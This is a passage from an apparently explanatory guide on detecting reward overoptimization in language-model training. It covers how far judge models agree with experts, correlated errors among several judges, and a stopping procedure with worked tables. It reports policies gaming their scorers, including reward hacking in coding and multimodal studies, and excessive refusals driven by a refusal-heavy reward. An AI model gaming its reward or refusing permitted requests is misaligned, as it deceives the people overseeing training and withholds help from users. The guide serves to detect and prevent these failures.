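Dropout also can't add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* similarly points out that methods applied during training don't repair a rubric's defects. As with POW3R, a developer should probably exempt criteria for rare, serious failures from dropout.

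### Can other models serve as the reference?

Most of these studies use one or more language models as the reference. If the reference shares a bias with the training judge, both scores can rise while responses get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that its gold labels may not match what people want, which is a version of the same problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain. They used macro-F1, which combines accuracy on passes and on failures, with 100 as a perfect score:

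| Scorer | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel verdict | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agreed with the experts more than the weak judge did, which supports the main finding about that judge. But the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the experts about as well as the panel did. The human marks therefore give little reason to trust the panel over the strong judge when they disagree, and some of the 15 to 28 percent of new credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The experts marked responses from GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against a judge, so the check doesn't show how well the panel resists exploitation.

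Other comparisons with human labels suggest that good judges can mark individual criteria about as well as people. Peng and colleagues collected human labels for 2,458 criteria applied to research reports and coding work. The best judges scored 94.7 percent on research reports, where people scored 94.5 percent, and 89.4 percent on coding work, where people scored 90.5 percent. Each score is the average of two accuracies, one for criteria that responses met and one for criteria they failed.

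Using several judges helps less than it might seem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language questions that 100 people had each answered. The number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Three judges with the same correlation would count as about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9 percent of the time. These questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, so the figures may differ for marking rubrics.

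A model-based reference is therefore better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Even if the proxy and reference scores both rise, people should compare some of the responses without seeing either score.

### When to stop

Each dimension can fail at a different time. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied rewards built from several reward models and found that correlations between them affect the point where each stops being a useful guide, which is another reason to monitor every dimension separately. Testing the policy before training is not enough, because *SimHack* (2026) found in coding tasks that more hacking at the start did not necessarily mean that hacking would take over sooner.

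1. **Choose a reference for each dimension before training.** This could be a program, a judge from a different model family or a human rating. The developer should check it against human ratings of that dimension and collect at least 300 prompts that the policy will not train on.
2. **Set a margin for noise.** If the change in a response's rating has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average change over 300 prompts has a standard error of 1.2 / √300, or 0.07. A margin of 0.15 is about twice that.
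3. **Run both scorers every 20 to 25 steps and save the policy each time.** The self-internalization gap can run alongside them if the score uses rubrics.
4. **Confirm any fall at the next check.** With seven dimensions and 20 checks, there are 140 comparisons, and chance alone could easily push a few of them past the margin.
5. **Compare the two scores before deciding what to do:**

| Training score | Reference score | Likely explanation | Response |
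|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Real improvement | Continue |
| Rises | Stays flat | New credit is no longer deserved | Read the newly credited responses and prepare to stop |
| Rises | Falls | The policy is exploiting the scorer | Return to an earlier version and repair the scorer |
| Falls | Falls | A real trade-off with another dimension | Change the weights or set a minimum |

Suppose the medical assistant's developer gets these average ratings, with the training score first and the reference second:

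| Step | Accuracy | Usefulness | Average reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 / 2.5 | 2.3 / 2.2 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 2.75 |
| 200 | 3.1 / 2.8 | 3.1 / 3.0 | 2.90 |
| 300 | 3.3 / 2.5 | 3.4 / 3.2 | 2.85 |
| 400 | 3.5 / 2.3 | 3.6 / 3.3 | 2.80 |

The average reference score has fallen by 0.10 from its peak, which is within the margin. But the reference score for accuracy has fallen by 0.5, while the training score for accuracy has kept rising. The developer should return to step 200, read the responses whose accuracy the two scorers rate differently, and fix the accuracy scorer before training further.

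The test set for safety also needs harmless prompts, to catch excessive refusals. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that strongly encouraged refusal. The reward rose, but a stronger model classed 42.6 percent of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking. Rare failures, such as dangerous medical instructions, also need their own prompts, because a failure that occurs in 1 percent of responses will appear only about three times in a set of 300. A developer should investigate every confirmed case instead of waiting for an average to fall.

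Software can apply the stopping rule automatically. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run when a held-out evaluation declines. It wrongly stopped only 1.5 percent of healthy runs, but the training curves were simulated, so a developer should replay the rule on logs from past training runs before using it.

Before releasing the chosen version, the developer should have people compare its responses with the original model's, in random order and without seeing the rubric or scores. The raters should score both responses on each dimension and say which they would rather receive. If they prefer the original model's responses, the developer should not release the trained version, even if every automated score has improved.
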